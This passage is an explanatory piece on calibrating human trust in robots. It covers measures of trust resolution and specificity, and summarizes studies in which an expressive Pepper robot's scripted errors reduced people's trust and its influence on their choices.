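- *Resolution* is whether trust changes when capability does. Someone who trusts a robot equally at 60% and 90% successful grasps has poor resolution.
- *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to the right function. Someone who has seen reliable grasping and assumes that handovers will be reliable too has poor specificity.

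The tester can ask people how many of the next 20 handovers will succeed, then count how many do. The tester needs to total overestimates and underestimates separately, because they can cancel out in an average. If the robot succeeds 75% of the time, and half the people expect 95% while the other half expect 55%, the average error is zero although everybody is wrong by 20 points. The first group may put a hand where the robot will drop a cup, and the second may refuse help they need. The tester can also watch whether people act on their estimates during the same session, for example by overriding the robot or stepping back unnecessarily.

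### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Robots can win people over with gestures and eye contact as well as by being easy to read. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues examined what happens to trust when such a robot makes mistakes. They studied conversation, and the robot's gestures did not show people where it was about to move, so the results apply to legible motion only by analogy.

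In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded with one group, and spoke the same words without moving to the other. Each man chatted with the robot, chose an item for surviving on a desert island and ranked five paintings. The robot then argued for different choices, and the researchers counted how often the men changed their minds. Pepper made no errors in the first two interactions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons. The researchers also recorded brain activity at the front of the head and measured oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, in the men's saliva.

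The firmest result is that the robot's influence on decisions fell by more than half once it began making errors, and that reported trust dropped sharply for both versions. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive.

The researchers also conclude that errors count against the expressive robot more than the still one, but the support for this is less direct. With the expressive robot, closer coordination between two brain regions predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence. This pattern did not appear with the still robot. However, the analyses were exploratory, and with about 25 men in each group, a pattern that appears in only one group is weak evidence that the groups differ. The errors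 also came last in every session, when people may have been tired or bored. Topoglu and colleagues checked this with validation analyses that varied the order, and report small effects in the same direction.

*Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors* found that mistakes also affected trust more than politeness did for robots that do not look human. People had the least trust in robots that behaved incorrectly, and politeness made only a marginal difference to trust in a mobile robot that behaved correctly.

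A comparable experiment on motion would give a legible arm and a predictable arm the same error rate, and measure how often people relied on each before and after its first mistake. People may forgive a mistake more easily if they can see it coming and have time to step in. But they may also blame the legible arm more, because its swing towards the wrong cup looked deliberate.
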